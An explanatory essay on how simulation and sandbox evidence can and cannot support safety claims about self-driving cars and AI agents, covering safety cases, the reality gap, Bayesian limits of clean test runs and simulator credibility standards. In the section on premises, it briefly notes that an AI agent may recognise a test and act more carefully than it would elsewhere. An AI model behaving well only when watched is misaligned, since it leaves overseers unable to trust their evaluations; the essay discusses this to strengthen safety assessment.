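# How far simulation evidence can support the deployment of autonomous agents

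## What is simulation evidence, and what is it asked to prove?

Simulation evidence comes from running a system in an environment that developers have modelled, wholly or in part, instead of the one where they will deploy it. Makers of self-driving cars rely on it heavily, as do engineers who design controllers for industrial plants and companies that build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating software tools). All three cite it to argue that a system is safe enough to release.

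Suppose a company has run its driving system for city streets through 10,000 simulated pedestrian crossings. In each run a modelled pedestrian steps into the road at walking pace, sometimes from behind a parked van, sometimes in rain or at dusk, and the car stops. The company can report that this version of the software avoided a collision in all 10,000 runs, but it would like to say that the car will not hit people on real streets. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) distinguishes between a property that the system showed inside the test environment and a conclusion about deployment. The first supports the second only as far as certain assumptions hold, for instance that the simulator represents the sensors and the timing faithfully and that the runs included the events that matter.

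In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must prove their systems through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and the virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer sets out its reasoning in a document called a safety case, which an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews.

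### Where a test result sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument with which a developer tries to show that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated setting. It has three parts: a claim (the car is safe enough on these streets), evidence (test results, design analyses, records) and an argument for why the evidence establishes the claim. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add a fourth, the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. They also stress that the burden of proof lies with the developer, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The claim must also concern an outcome rather than a process, because a reviewer can accept that "we tested with the best available methods" and still not know whether the car is safe.

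*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows how individual tests support the top-level claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life. It divides that claim into safety inside a defined operating context and safety when the system strays outside it. For automated vehicles, this context is usually called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work. Inside the context, the developer must show that the design deals adequately with every hazardous scenario, and engineers derive safety requirements from those scenarios. For example, the company's car might be required to stop, from any speed up to 50 km/h, before reaching a pedestrian who walks into the lane. Test results then serve as evidence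 that the car meets that requirement.

To conclude that testing demonstrates a requirement, Hawkins and colleagues ask for support on four points: the system passed the tests, the tests were sufficient for the requirement across the whole operating context, the test platform was representative of the real system, and the team ran the tests in a trustworthy way. Ten thousand clean runs establish only the first point. If every run involved an adult at midday, the tests would not be sufficient, because they would leave out children and night-time conditions. Representativeness is comparatively easy to show for a real car on a real road, but it takes a lot of work when the road is simulated.

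Buhl and colleagues report the objection that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. They also found little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners think well of them. For simulation evidence, safety cases have one clear advantage: the developer has to write down why the simulated runs support conclusions about driving on real roads, so others can challenge the reasoning.

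### Why developers simulate at all

Engineers cannot use a real child to test whether a car stops for a running child. A dummy on a test track is safer, but each run takes time and staff, and the track has only one street. Simulation lets engineers stage rare or dangerous events, start testing before a complete vehicle exists, and produce new test cases quickly and cheaply. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, adds that a software change can make new evidence necessary, which is a serious problem when demonstrating safety on roads alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. Engineers can rerun a simulated test suite overnight after such a change.

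### Which parts are real

People use "simulation" for arrangements that have little in common except that some part of the deployment setting is missing. The table sorts the main forms by which parts of that setting remain real. The names ending in "in-the-loop" are standard in the car industry, and the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles define each of them.

| Form | Real | Modelled or absent |
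|---|---|---|
| Fully modelled world (model-in-the-loop) | Nothing physical; the driving logic is itself a model | Car, sensors, street, pedestrian |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software, close to its final form | The car's own computer, sensors, car, street, pedestrian |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software on the car's own electronics | Whatever the electronics connect to: sensor signals, car, street, pedestrian |
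| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car, on a track or test bed | Pedestrian, other traffic, some or all of the street |
| Replay of recorded data | Sensor recordings from a real drive, and the software that processes them | Any response of the world to what the software does |
| Digital twin | A flow of data from one particular machine or plant | How that machine or plant would respond to a new action |
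| Sandbox for an AI agent | The agent, and often working copies of the software it uses | Live accounts, other people, lasting consequences |

Lambertenghi and colleagues observe that these labels do not specify which components are simulated. They propose that researchers state this separately for six components: the road and weather, the other road users, perception, localization (the car's estimate of its own position), actuation (steering, braking and the motion of the car), and the computer with its driving software.

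A test with more real hardware is not always better. *Using simulation*, by Ryan, Fetcher and Imai, describes trials in which a real automated golf cart with real sensors drove on rollers in a test room, facing a panel that showed a person or a car. Because the room was small, the team scaled down the distances at which the cart should slow or stop. The vision sensors had been fairly accurate at the range assumed in the specification, but at these shorter distances their readings varied widely, a problem the test room had created.

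Replay is limited in a different way, because the recorded surroundings do not respond to the software's actions. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance calls this kind of test open-loop. If the human driver braked in the original recording, the car slows down in the replay whatever the new software commands. Engineers can therefore learn whether the software detects the pedestrian and when it would first brake, but they cannot see the effect of that braking. In a closed-loop test, the modelled world responds to each action, so if the software brakes late, the pedestrian is closer in the next frame.

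A digital twin is a model of one particular physical system that engineers keep up to date with data from that system. The twin of a chemical reactor takes in the reactor's current temperatures and pressures, and an engineer can try a new valve setting on the twin before changing the real valve. The simulation starts from measured conditions, but everything it shows after the valve change is a prediction.

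A sandbox is an isolated software environment where an AI agent can act without affecting real systems. Its strengths and weaknesses are nearly the reverse of the driving simulator's. The agent can be the one the developer means to release, and its surroundings may be working software too. For example, WebArena, a set of test tasks for web-browsing agents, supplies self-hosted applications for the agent to operate. But nothing in the sandbox is at stake. Singh and colleagues conclude that high task success there shows the agent can finish tasks with the authority it has inside the sandbox, but gives no evidence that permission controls would contain it if it had access to real accounts.

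### How a simulated verdict can be wrong

Engineers check a simulator in two ways. Verification checks whether they built it as specified. For example, if the specification has the pedestrian walking at 5 km/h, the code must move the figure at 5 km/h. (The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues also uses "verification" for checking the driving system against its own requirements.) Validation checks whether the simulator matches reality closely enough for a stated purpose. A simulator can pass verification and still fail validation, because the specification may leave out something that matters on the street, such as glare from a low sun in the camera.

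The stated purpose in that definition is usually called the context of use. It covers the exact question the simulation is meant to answer and the part the answer plays in the decision. The University of York's *Using simulation* gives the example of sensing. To test whether a car detects people, engineers need simulated signals that match those of the real sensors in detail, including accurate effects of the environment, but they don't need a detailed model of how the car moves. To test whether the car stops within 20 metres on wet asphalt, they would need good models of the brakes and tyres. A simulator that is valid for the detection test may therefore be useless for the braking test.

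Coverage is how much of the range of situations met in deployment the tests represent. Hawkins and colleagues want test cases for every safety requirement, for the features of the operating context and their combinations, for the expected operating scenarios, and for edge cases, which are improbable, hard-to-predict events that could do great harm. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten car speeds, ten distances at which the pedestrian appears, five levels of light, five kinds of weather and four kinds of pedestrian make 10,000 combinations. Running each one once would take the company's whole campaign, without including a parked van or a second pedestrian.

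However broad the coverage, each run is also subject to the reality gap, which is the set of differences between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Many of these differences are harmless. For example, a simulated car may brake at the same moment as a real one even if the buildings around it look unrealistic. The gap makes a test result wrong when the agent passes in simulation but would fail in reality, or the reverse.

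A false clearance is a test that the system passes in simulation and fails in reality. For example, the modelled camera might detect a dark coat at dusk from 40 metres while the real camera manages only 20, so the simulated car stops and the real one does not. A false alarm is a test that the system fails in simulation and passes in reality, perhaps because the modelled tyres grip less than real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who call the first error false confidence, point out that false alarms lead engineers to investigate defects in the simulator instead of defects in the car. That wastes money, but a false clearance can put a dangerous car on the road, and nothing in the simulated record distinguishes it from a correct pass. Engineers can expose either error directly with a paired test, in which they run the same test in simulation and in reality and compare the results.

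### Four uses, in order of the support they need

Finding failures is the least demanding use of simulation. When a simulated car hits a simulated pedestrian, engineers can investigate the failure in the code or on a track, and if it turns out to be a false alarm, they have lost some hours. Singh and colleagues accept that a coarse model of how things move may be enough for a debugging claim with little at stake. But a run that finds no failures doesn't show that there are none, because a simulator that is good at exposing some faults may miss others.

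Comparing two versions of a system requires more of the simulator. The company may want to know whether its new braking software is better than the old. The simulator can be wrong about absolute performance, provided that its errors are similar enough for both versions that it still ranks them correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable when the versions differ in something the simulator models badly, as when the new one depends more on a sensor whose simulated signal is too clean.

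A comparison also needs repeatable runs. Ryan and colleagues tested the golf cart's software in a fully virtual environment as well, where the simulator got through only about 57 seconds of real-time data each minute. The lag built up and the timing varied between tests, so when a result differed after a software change, the team could no longer assume that the change was the cause.

A pass or fail verdict replaces the comparison with a judgment of whether this car stops in this situation. The simulator must then be accurate in absolute terms, especially near the boundary between stopping and not stopping, and the main worry becomes clearing a car that would not stop. The European Union's 2022 rules do not allow approval tests to rely on computer simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including one in which a pedestrian target crosses the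 lane at 5 km/h, also with objects such as a ball or a shopping bag present where relevant. For untested conditions inside the operational design domain, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority in some other way that the vehicle stays under safe control, which leaves a large role for simulation.

A pass or fail verdict does not establish how often a system will fail in use. For example, under UN Regulation 171, a driver-assistance system counts as having a declared capability if it shows the required behaviour in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. That threshold is workable for a declaration, but nobody could use it to estimate how many collisions to expect in a year of driving.

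Estimating how often harm will occur in use is the most demanding of the four. Even if the company drew its 10,000 crossings at random from those its cars will encounter, and every simulated result matched what would happen on the street, a test with no failures would only let it say with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than about one crossing in 3,300. A fleet that encounters a million such crossings a year could still have up to about 300 failures.

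The generous assumptions also rarely hold. Developers deliberately choose hard cases to find faults, so the pass rate doesn't estimate how often the system would succeed in traffic until they weight each case by how often it occurs there. Someone also has to estimate how badly people would be hurt and account for the kinds of accident that no test case contained. More runs reduce statistical uncertainty but don't correct errors in the model, such as a simulated camera with twice the range of the real one.

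## When does a simulated result support a claim about the real world?

To get from 10,000 clean simulated crossings to a claim about real streets, the company needs premises that its test log does not contain. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Result: the car stopped for the pedestrian in every simulated run.
2. Representation: the simulator includes everything that matters to whether the car stops.
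3. Coverage: the runs include the situations that the car will meet in deployment.
4. Same behaviour: the driving system acts in the test as it would on the street.
5. Conclusion: the car will stop for pedestrians on the street.

The simulation supplies only the result, so the company has to support the other premises with outside evidence, such as brake measurements or traffic data. If any of those premises is false, the conclusion can be false even though no simulated run failed.

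Suppose a driving simulator models wet asphalt but not wet leaves. In autumn, the real car could slide through a crossing where the simulated car always stopped in time, and more simulated runs would not reveal the problem. The omission would not weaken a claim about detecting people, which does not depend on grip.

Even with an excellent simulator, tests can miss conditions that matter. The software may model leaves very well, but if no run includes leaves on the road, the results provide no evidence about that condition. Developers testing AI agents can easily leave out interactions between them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent that processes new hires and must coordinate with agents that grant computer access and set up payroll. They warn that agents that are safe individually may not be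 safe as a group, because one agent's error can spread and grow as the others act on it. Testing each agent alone cannot show whether this would happen.

The system being tested may also behave differently in the test than in real use. Driving software may react sooner on a fast office computer than on the car's hardware. An AI agent may have fewer permissions in the sandbox than in its real job, or it may recognise that it is in a test and act more carefully than it would elsewhere. In these cases the conclusion would not follow even if the modelled world and the list of test cases were both flawless.

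### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

Engineers need much less evidence to show that a simulated failure applies to the real world than to show that a simulated pass does. If the simulated car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, they can set up the same encounter on a track with a dummy. If the real car hits the dummy too, they have shown that the hazard is real, however crude the simulator was. The track test is still necessary because the failure may occur only in the simulator.

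Engineers have no equivalent way to settle what a clean simulation record means. They could repeat some of the passing runs on the track and find that the car stops there too, but this would check only cases they had already thought of. If the simulator doesn't model wet leaves, no number of passing runs can show whether the car would stop on them.

Treating a clean record in simulation as proof that a car is safe is the fallacy of affirming the consequent: a safe car would pass, this car passed, so this car is safe. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) illustrates the mistake with a person who promises to stay at home if it rains. Finding that person at home does not show that it is raining, because they may have stayed in for another reason. Similarly, an unsafe car can pass because the simulator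 lacks the conditions in which the car would fail.

A clean record can still be evidence, but its strength depends on how probable the same record would have been if the car were unsafe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), the philosopher Wendy Parker proposed that scientists assess simulation results in a similar way, drawing on Deborah Mayo's notion of a "severe test", which a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass. Parker complained that much model evaluation does little more than compare simulated output with observations.

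### Why extra runs stop helping

A short calculation shows how much a clean record can be worth. Assume that a safe system always passes and that an unsafe system has one hazard, such as sliding on leaves. An unsafe system can then pass all its runs in two ways:

- With probability b, the simulator omits the hazard, so the system passes however often engineers run the test.
- With probability 1 − b, the simulator represents the hazard, and each run has a probability p of exposing it. The system gets through n independent runs by luck with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

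Altogether, an unsafe system passes every run with probability

b + (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ.

The odds of safety are the chance that the system is safe divided by the chance that it is unsafe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies these odds by the probability of a clean record for a safe system (here 1) divided by its probability for an unsafe one. As n grows, (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the multiplier rises towards 1/b, but never exceeds it.

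For example, suppose the company's engineers think before testing that there is a 20% chance the car is unsafe, so the odds that it is safe are 4 to 1. They also think there is a 10% chance that the simulator omits the hazard, so b = 0.1. Clean runs can multiply the odds of safety by at most 10, to 40 to 1, so the chance that the car is unsafe can't fall below 1 in 41, or about 2.4%.

The table gives the chance that the car is unsafe after different numbers of clean runs, assuming each run has a 1% chance of exposing a hazard that the simulator represents.

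| Clean runs | b = 0 (nothing omitted) | b = 0.01 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 8.4% | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.25% | 2.4% |

The first hundred runs are nearly as useful with a flawed simulator as with a perfect one. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 runs gains the company almost nothing unless b is zero. To bring the chance of an unsafe car down to 1%, the company would need a simulator with b of about 4% or less, and to reach 0.1% it would need b of about 0.4% or less. Beyond a certain point, money is better spent on improving the simulator, or on finding out how good it is, than on more runs.

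Let b be the chance that an unsafe car would pass every run even if the dangerous situation came up, and let p be the chance that a single run exposes the flaw otherwise. Poor coverage lowers p. If the dangerous situation comes up so rarely that p is one in 100,000, and b is 0.1, then 10,000 clean runs lower the chance that the car is unsafe only from 20% to 18.6%. If the situation never comes up, p is zero and the runs provide no evidence about how the car would handle it. A system that behaves well only when tested would also pass every run, so engineers should add the chance of that to b.

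No number of simulated runs will measure b. It has to come from evidence about the simulator, and although formal procedures exist for gathering that evidence, some judgement always remains. Engineers meet a similar problem when they turn test counts into a degree of confidence. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give the example of a detector for traffic cones at construction sites, which found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Their method divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It computes the uncertainty as 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations, which here gives only 0.0008. They added further uncertainty to this figure for things such as the unknown quality of the data, which counting more cones from the same data would not have settled.

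### What a second simulator adds

The company might buy a second simulator from another supplier, run the same crossings and again see no collisions. Suppose each simulator has a 10% chance of omitting the hazard. If the omissions are independent, the chance that both omit it is 1%, and enough clean runs in both could lower the chance that the car is unsafe to about 0.25%. But if the second simulator omits everything the first does, that chance can't fall below 2.4%, the same limit as with one simulator. Even if the second would include one in five of the hazards the first omits, the limit falls only to about 2.0%.

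Two simulators are quite likely to omit the same things. Their makers may use the same tyre data and accident reports, and the company may give both suppliers the same list of relevant weather conditions. If leaves are not on that list, neither simulator will include them.

Earth scientists often compare a computer's approximate solution to a set of equations with the exact solution. A mismatch can reveal an error in the code, but Oreskes and colleagues point out that a match doesn't show whether either solution corresponds to reality, since both start from the same equations. Disagreement is often more useful than agreement. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. At least one simulator must then be wrong, and engineers have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

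Developers of AI agents may use one language model to play the customer in a sandbox and a similar model to grade the agent's work. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same inputs, so the simulated customer may never raise a problem that the grader would also overlook. They advise organisations to combine different kinds of evidence, including simulations, records of actual use and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Each of these methods has weaknesses, but they are less likely to share them.

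### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

So far we have assumed that engineers can have a good simulator, or at least one that is good to a known degree. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether that makes sense. The ecologist Rykiel (1996) found that some of his colleagues considered model validation essential, some considered it impossible, and others thought a model could only be shown to be invalid.

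Oreskes and colleagues are among those who argue that nobody can show that a model of a natural system "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", which is how the Department of Energy defined validation. They were responding to that definition at a time when the US government was planning to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and needed computer models to argue that the site would be safe.

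Their main reason is that natural systems are open. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, the author specifies everything that affects the result. A groundwater model depends on properties of the rock that scientists have measured in only a few places, and drilling enough holes to measure them everywhere would change how the water flows. A city street is similarly open, because engineers can measure the grip of some road surfaces on some days but must assume the rest.

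A model can match observations and still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output. For example, a simulated car with brakes that are too weak and tyres that grip too well might stop at exactly the right distance on dry asphalt because the two errors cancel, but they may not cancel on ice. Modellers also adjust their inputs until the output fits the data they have. Some then test the model on data they had held back, but Oreskes and colleagues observe that the model usually fits these data poorly, so modellers adjust it again and the held-back data become part of the tuning.

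They also cite a review of five cases in which researchers compared a model's predictions with what later happened. None of the five models predicted accurately. In several cases, the modellers had used data from too short a period to show the full range of natural conditions.

Oreskes and colleagues argue that observations can confirm a model to some degree, and that the support grows with the number and variety of successful comparisons. They would therefore test a model even in conditions that the decision does not depend on. The Yucca Mountain modellers had objected that such tests waste money and could lead people to reject a model that was good enough for the job. Oreskes and colleagues concede that this may sometimes happen, but reply that a failed test helps show where the model stops working.

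If Oreskes and colleagues are right, a car maker should not write "our simulator is validated" in its safety case. It could report how closely simulated braking distances matched real ones, on which surfaces and at what speeds, and say where it has no data. Oreskes and colleagues put the burden of showing this on the modeller whenever public safety is at stake. They also think models are most useful for challenging what people already believe, which for a car maker would mean using the simulator mainly to look for failures.

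Their argument is sound, but as they acknowledge, it applies to every scientific hypothesis, so an approval authority can't use it to decide whether to trust one simulator more than another. An authority deciding whether to allow a car on the road can accept some doubt. To judge whether the remaining doubt is small enough, it needs a standard that some simulators meet and others do not.

### Adequate for what?

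Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that scientists should test the hypothesis that a simulation model is adequate for a particular purpose. She agrees with Oreskes and colleagues that nobody can establish the truth of a simulation model. But she thinks it is usually a mistake even to try to confirm one, because modellers know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. If people think a model has been confirmed in general, they may trust it on questions where its simplifications matter.

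Her definition is fairly strict. A model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if, whenever people use it that way, they are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model that forecasters use to predict whether a hurricane will push the sea above dangerous levels at certain places on the US coast within 48 hours. Whether the model is adequate depends on the coast it represents, the forecasters, their method, the circumstances (a climate like today's and no power cuts) and the goal. A change in any of these may make the model inadequate, even if its code stays the same.

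A more realistic model is not necessarily a better one. Large errors in one part of a model may not matter if another part compensates for them, or if users correct them afterwards, as weather forecasters do with known biases. A model can also be accurate enough to estimate one quantity but not another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables.

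Parker distinguishes two ways to test a model's adequacy through its performance. In a direct test, evaluators try the model in a sample of the uses they care about. The company could randomly sample the crossings for which it intends to rely on the simulator, run a paired test of each, and count how often the verdicts agree. Direct tests are sometimes impossible or unacceptable. Directly testing a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor, for example, would mean waiting for a leak. Scientists can instead test indirectly, such as by checking whether the model predicts the spread of other materials in other places. But if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there only weakly supports using the model for the reactor. Similarly, a paired test with an adult-sized dummy at midday only weakly supports a claim about a child at night.

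Much of the engineering work on driving simulators does not test adequacy in this sense. Of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 76% tried to reduce the reality gap, mostly by making traffic scenarios, road users or sensor signals more realistic. They caution that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would give the same result. A company that cites a more realistic camera model still has to show that simulations using that model predict stopping correctly.

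On Parker's view, a developer can use simulation to support a deployment claim if the claim is specific and there is evidence that the simulator succeeds at testing that claim. A simulator could be adequate for showing that a car stops from 50 km/h on dry asphalt, but the developer would have to argue separately that it is adequate for wet leaves.

Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to this kind of standard. The Yucca Mountain modellers had said their models needed only to be adequate for complying with federal regulations, and Oreskes and colleagues answered that this assumes the regulations are adequate. Similarly, an automated driving company could choose an easy purpose, show that its simulator is adequate for it, and present the result as proof of safety. Parker's account does not prevent this, but it makes the purpose visible, so a reviewer can reject it. She also admits that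 evaluators who judge a model adequate often don't explain how they combined the different pieces of evidence.

Adequacy is also harder to judge when one group produces the data or simulator and another uses it. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that this separation can make adequacy for purpose a poor tool for evaluating data. Her argument is about data, but a similar problem could arise when a supplier sells a simulator to many car makers. Judging adequacy then requires both the supplier's knowledge of what the simulator leaves out and each car maker's knowledge of what it wants to claim.

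### Are physical tests better evidence?

Many people would settle these doubts with physical tests, assuming that an experiment is better evidence than a simulation. The philosopher Francesco Guala gave one reason for thinking so. In an experiment, scientists study an object made of the same stuff as the thing they want to know about, so the same causes are at work in both. They can therefore treat the object as a "black box", without knowing why it behaves as it does. For example, a real tyre slides on leaves even if nobody understands the friction between them, whereas a simulated tyre slides only if a programmer has made it do so.

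Winsberg (2008), in *A tale of two methods*, doubts that experiments differ from simulations because they share a material with what they represent. He imagines two physicists who want to understand jets of gas near black holes. One sends shock waves through a tank of fluid and the other runs a computer simulation. Neither is studying a black hole, so both must argue that what they observe also holds for the gas jets. He also notes that an engineer can simulate a silicon chip on a silicon computer. The shared material doesn't explain why the simulation works, since a computer made of gallium arsenide would do just as well. For Winsberg, experiments and simulations differ in the background knowledge researchers use to argue that their results carry over.

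On this view, a test track is also a stand-in for the street. It uses a dummy on rails in place of a child, and its markings may be better than the street's, so the company has to explain why track results apply to the street, just as it does for simulation results. The two explanations will draw on different knowledge. For the simulator, the company has to show that its engineers can model tyres and cameras well enough.

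Parker takes a similar position in *Does matter really matter* (2009). She argues that a computer simulation study is itself a material experiment, because someone is running a physical machine, and she questions how far using the same material as the target helps to justify conclusions about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good computer model of the solar system represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. If these philosophers are right, a reviewer should judge each piece of evidence by how well the test matches the street in the respects that matter to the claim, rather than by whether it comes from a test track or a computer.

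In *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, Roush (2017) defends a more limited form of the traditional view. She compares an experiment and a simulation that address the same question, conducted by equally skilled people with the same background knowledge. She argues that the experiment is better whenever the answer depends partly on something nobody yet knows.

Her main example is an experiment from around 1910, in which Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles, which are small and positively charged, at very thin gold foil and found that some bounced almost straight back. Nobody knew then how positive charge was distributed inside an atom, but the experimenters did not need to know, because the gold atoms deflected the particles anyway. Someone simulating the experiment with the same knowledge, even on an unlimited computer, would have had to choose a structure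 for the atom. If they had spread the charge evenly, as the leading theory did, the simulation could only have shown what followed from that theory, not what real gold does.

Roush agrees with Guala that black-boxing is the experimenter's advantage, but not that shared material justifies it. A tyre and a ball can both be made of rubber, yet they move very differently. She thinks black-boxing is justified when the test object and the target belong to the same kind, meaning that what holds for one reliably holds for the other. She allows that manufactured things can form such kinds. A car from the production line with the released software is therefore a better guide to the fleet than a prototype that shares only the fleet's steel and rubber.

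In the calculation above, b is close to 1 for a hazard that nobody has thought of, unless the hazard emerges from parts that the engineers did model. On a real road, the same hazard can still cause a failure. Physical tests therefore have a role that simulation can't take over, especially when a system is new or is moving to an unfamiliar place. Roush accepts that physical tests don't have this advantage where engineers already know everything that determines the answer, as they may for braking on dry asphalt with well-measured brakes. Even then, engineers can use a physical test to check that they know as much as they think.

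An experiment can reveal an unknown hazard only if that hazard is present. If a company's driving simulator omits wet leaves, tests on a dry track in July won't expose the omission. The company is much more likely to discover the hazard by driving in November on the streets where it plans to operate, with a safety driver ready to brake.

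## How is a simulator shown to be good enough for a safety claim?

A company that wants to rely on its driving simulator has to explain to a reviewer which questions the simulator can be used to answer and how the company knows this. Engineers call this credibility assessment. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) define credibility as the confidence someone places in a model for a specific purpose, based on independent evidence. They concede that this judgement is subjective because no precise metric exists for it.

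Three schemes have shaped how simulators are assessed, all from fields where full-scale tests are expensive or dangerous. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano published the Predictive Capability Maturity Model in 2007 at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons. NASA issued its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008 and has revised it twice, most recently as 7009B. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for computer models of medical devices, in 2018.

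The schemes share most of their steps. These are easiest to see with the earlier example, the requirement that the car stops, from any speed up to 50 km/h, before it reaches a pedestrian who walks into the lane.

### The question and the stakes

V&V 40 starts with the "question of interest", the decision people have to make, stated without mentioning the model. Here the question is whether the car stops in time. The "context of use" then defines the simulator's role in answering it. For example, the engineers might write that track tests will cover dry roads and simulation will supply all the evidence for wet ones. If they wrote only that "simulation will support the braking assessment", a reviewer could not tell what the simulator has to predict accurately.

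Next the team rates what V&V 40 calls model risk, which depends on how much the decision rests on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. If the company uses the simulator only to choose which crossings to try on the track, the decision rests mostly on the track tests, and a fairly crude simulator will do. If simulated runs replace the wet-road tests, an error could put a car on the street that hits people, so the company has to do far more to justify the simulator. Physical tests therefore provide evidence about the car and also reduce how much the company must do to justify the simulator.

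*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the European Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, uses the same two considerations to determine whether a model or tool needs a full credibility assessment or none. The assessor decides the cases in between.

### Checking the code

Engineers check the simulator's code for mistakes before they compare its results with reality, because a coding error can otherwise cancel out an error in, for example, the brake model and produce a good match by accident. One way to do this check, called code verification, is to run a case with a known answer. A car that brakes at a constant 8 m/s² from 50 km/h must stop in 12.1 metres, so if the simulator gives 13 metres, something is wrong.

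A simulator gives approximate answers even when its code is correct, because it moves the world forward in small steps of time. With steps of a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres per step, so its simulated position at the moment of contact could be wrong by more than a metre. Engineers estimate this kind of error by repeatedly halving the step and rerunning the case until the result barely changes. The European rules require manufacturers to document such estimates and to search the range of possible inputs for combinations that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic.

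### Comparing with physical tests

Validation needs physical tests paired with simulations of the same tests, and V&V 40 covers both. The team considers how many cars it physically tested, under what range of conditions, and how accurately it measured them. It also checks that the simulated car had the same load, tyres and starting speed as the real one. After these checks, it compares the outputs. Possible outputs listed in the European rules include how often the sensors detect an object, how position and speed change over time, and when the car starts to brake.

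The company has to decide in advance how closely the simulator must match the real car. A half-metre error in stopping distance is harmless if the car usually stops with five metres to spare, but could mean a collision if it usually stops with thirty centimetres to spare. Averaging can hide such errors. If the simulated car stops a metre too late on dry roads and a metre too early on wet ones, the average error is zero, but the simulator underestimates stopping distances on wet roads, where the company wants to use it.

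Tuning the simulator also complicates the comparison. Engineers often cannot measure quantities such as tyre grip directly, so they adjust them until the simulated stops match those measured on the track. Manufacturers must document this procedure, which the rules call calibration. The runs used to set the grip are poor evidence that the simulator predicts stopping distance, since they would match even if the grip value were compensating for an error in the brake model.

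V&V 40 adds a judgement of applicability, which is how relevant the comparison is to the context of use. People may be tempted to skip it when the simulator matches the tests well. Suppose the simulator predicts wet-road stops well at 30 and 40 km/h, but the track's wet section is too short for tests at 50. The company can argue that the same physics applies at 50, but a reviewer should weigh that as an argument rather than as a test result.

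### Estimating the uncertainty

A simulated stopping distance looks exact, but the inputs are not. Say the engineers believe that the car needs 0.3 seconds to react, give or take 0.1, and then brakes at 8 m/s², give or take 0.5. From 50 km/h, the simulator's standard run has the car stopping after 16.2 metres:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration).

With the least favourable values, the car needs 18.4 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 17 metres ahead, the standard run counts as a pass, even though a car within the stated uncertainty would hit the pedestrian. The European rules therefore require the manufacturer to carry the uncertainties through the simulation and, where necessary, add safety margins. In this example, the company could count a run at 50 km/h as a pass only if the car stops with at least 2.2 metres to spare.

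Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs most need further measurement. Changing the delay by 0.1 seconds moves the stopping point by 1.4 metres, while changing the braking by 0.5 m/s² moves it by about 0.8 metres, so the engineers should measure the delay first. Anyone can do this by hand for two inputs, but for 50, the method that takes the least computation is to change each input slightly, one at a time, and rerun the simulation. According to Barbedienne and colleagues, this takes 51 runs, one more than the number of inputs.

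That method measures an input's effect only near one test case. An input that has almost no effect when the pedestrian is 40 metres away may decide the outcome at 17 metres. The Morris method, which Barbedienne and colleagues describe as a common first step, therefore repeats the procedure from many randomly chosen starting points. With 20 starting points, 50 inputs take 1,020 runs. Engineers then rank the inputs by the average size of their effect. An effect that varies widely between starting points is a sign that the input interacts with others.

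None of these calculations covers what the simulator leaves out, such as wet leaves. The European rules also call for manufacturers to quantify the uncertainty from their modelling assumptions, and suggest comparing different modelling approaches where possible. Comparing approaches helps with disputed choices, such as between two tyre models, but not with hazards that both models omit.

### Marking the limits

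The last step is to write down the conditions in which the evidence supports using the simulator. In the European rules, this "envelope" is the intended outcome of the whole assessment. The company's envelope might include dry and wet asphalt, speeds up to 40 km/h, and both adults and children, but exclude leaves, snow and ice.

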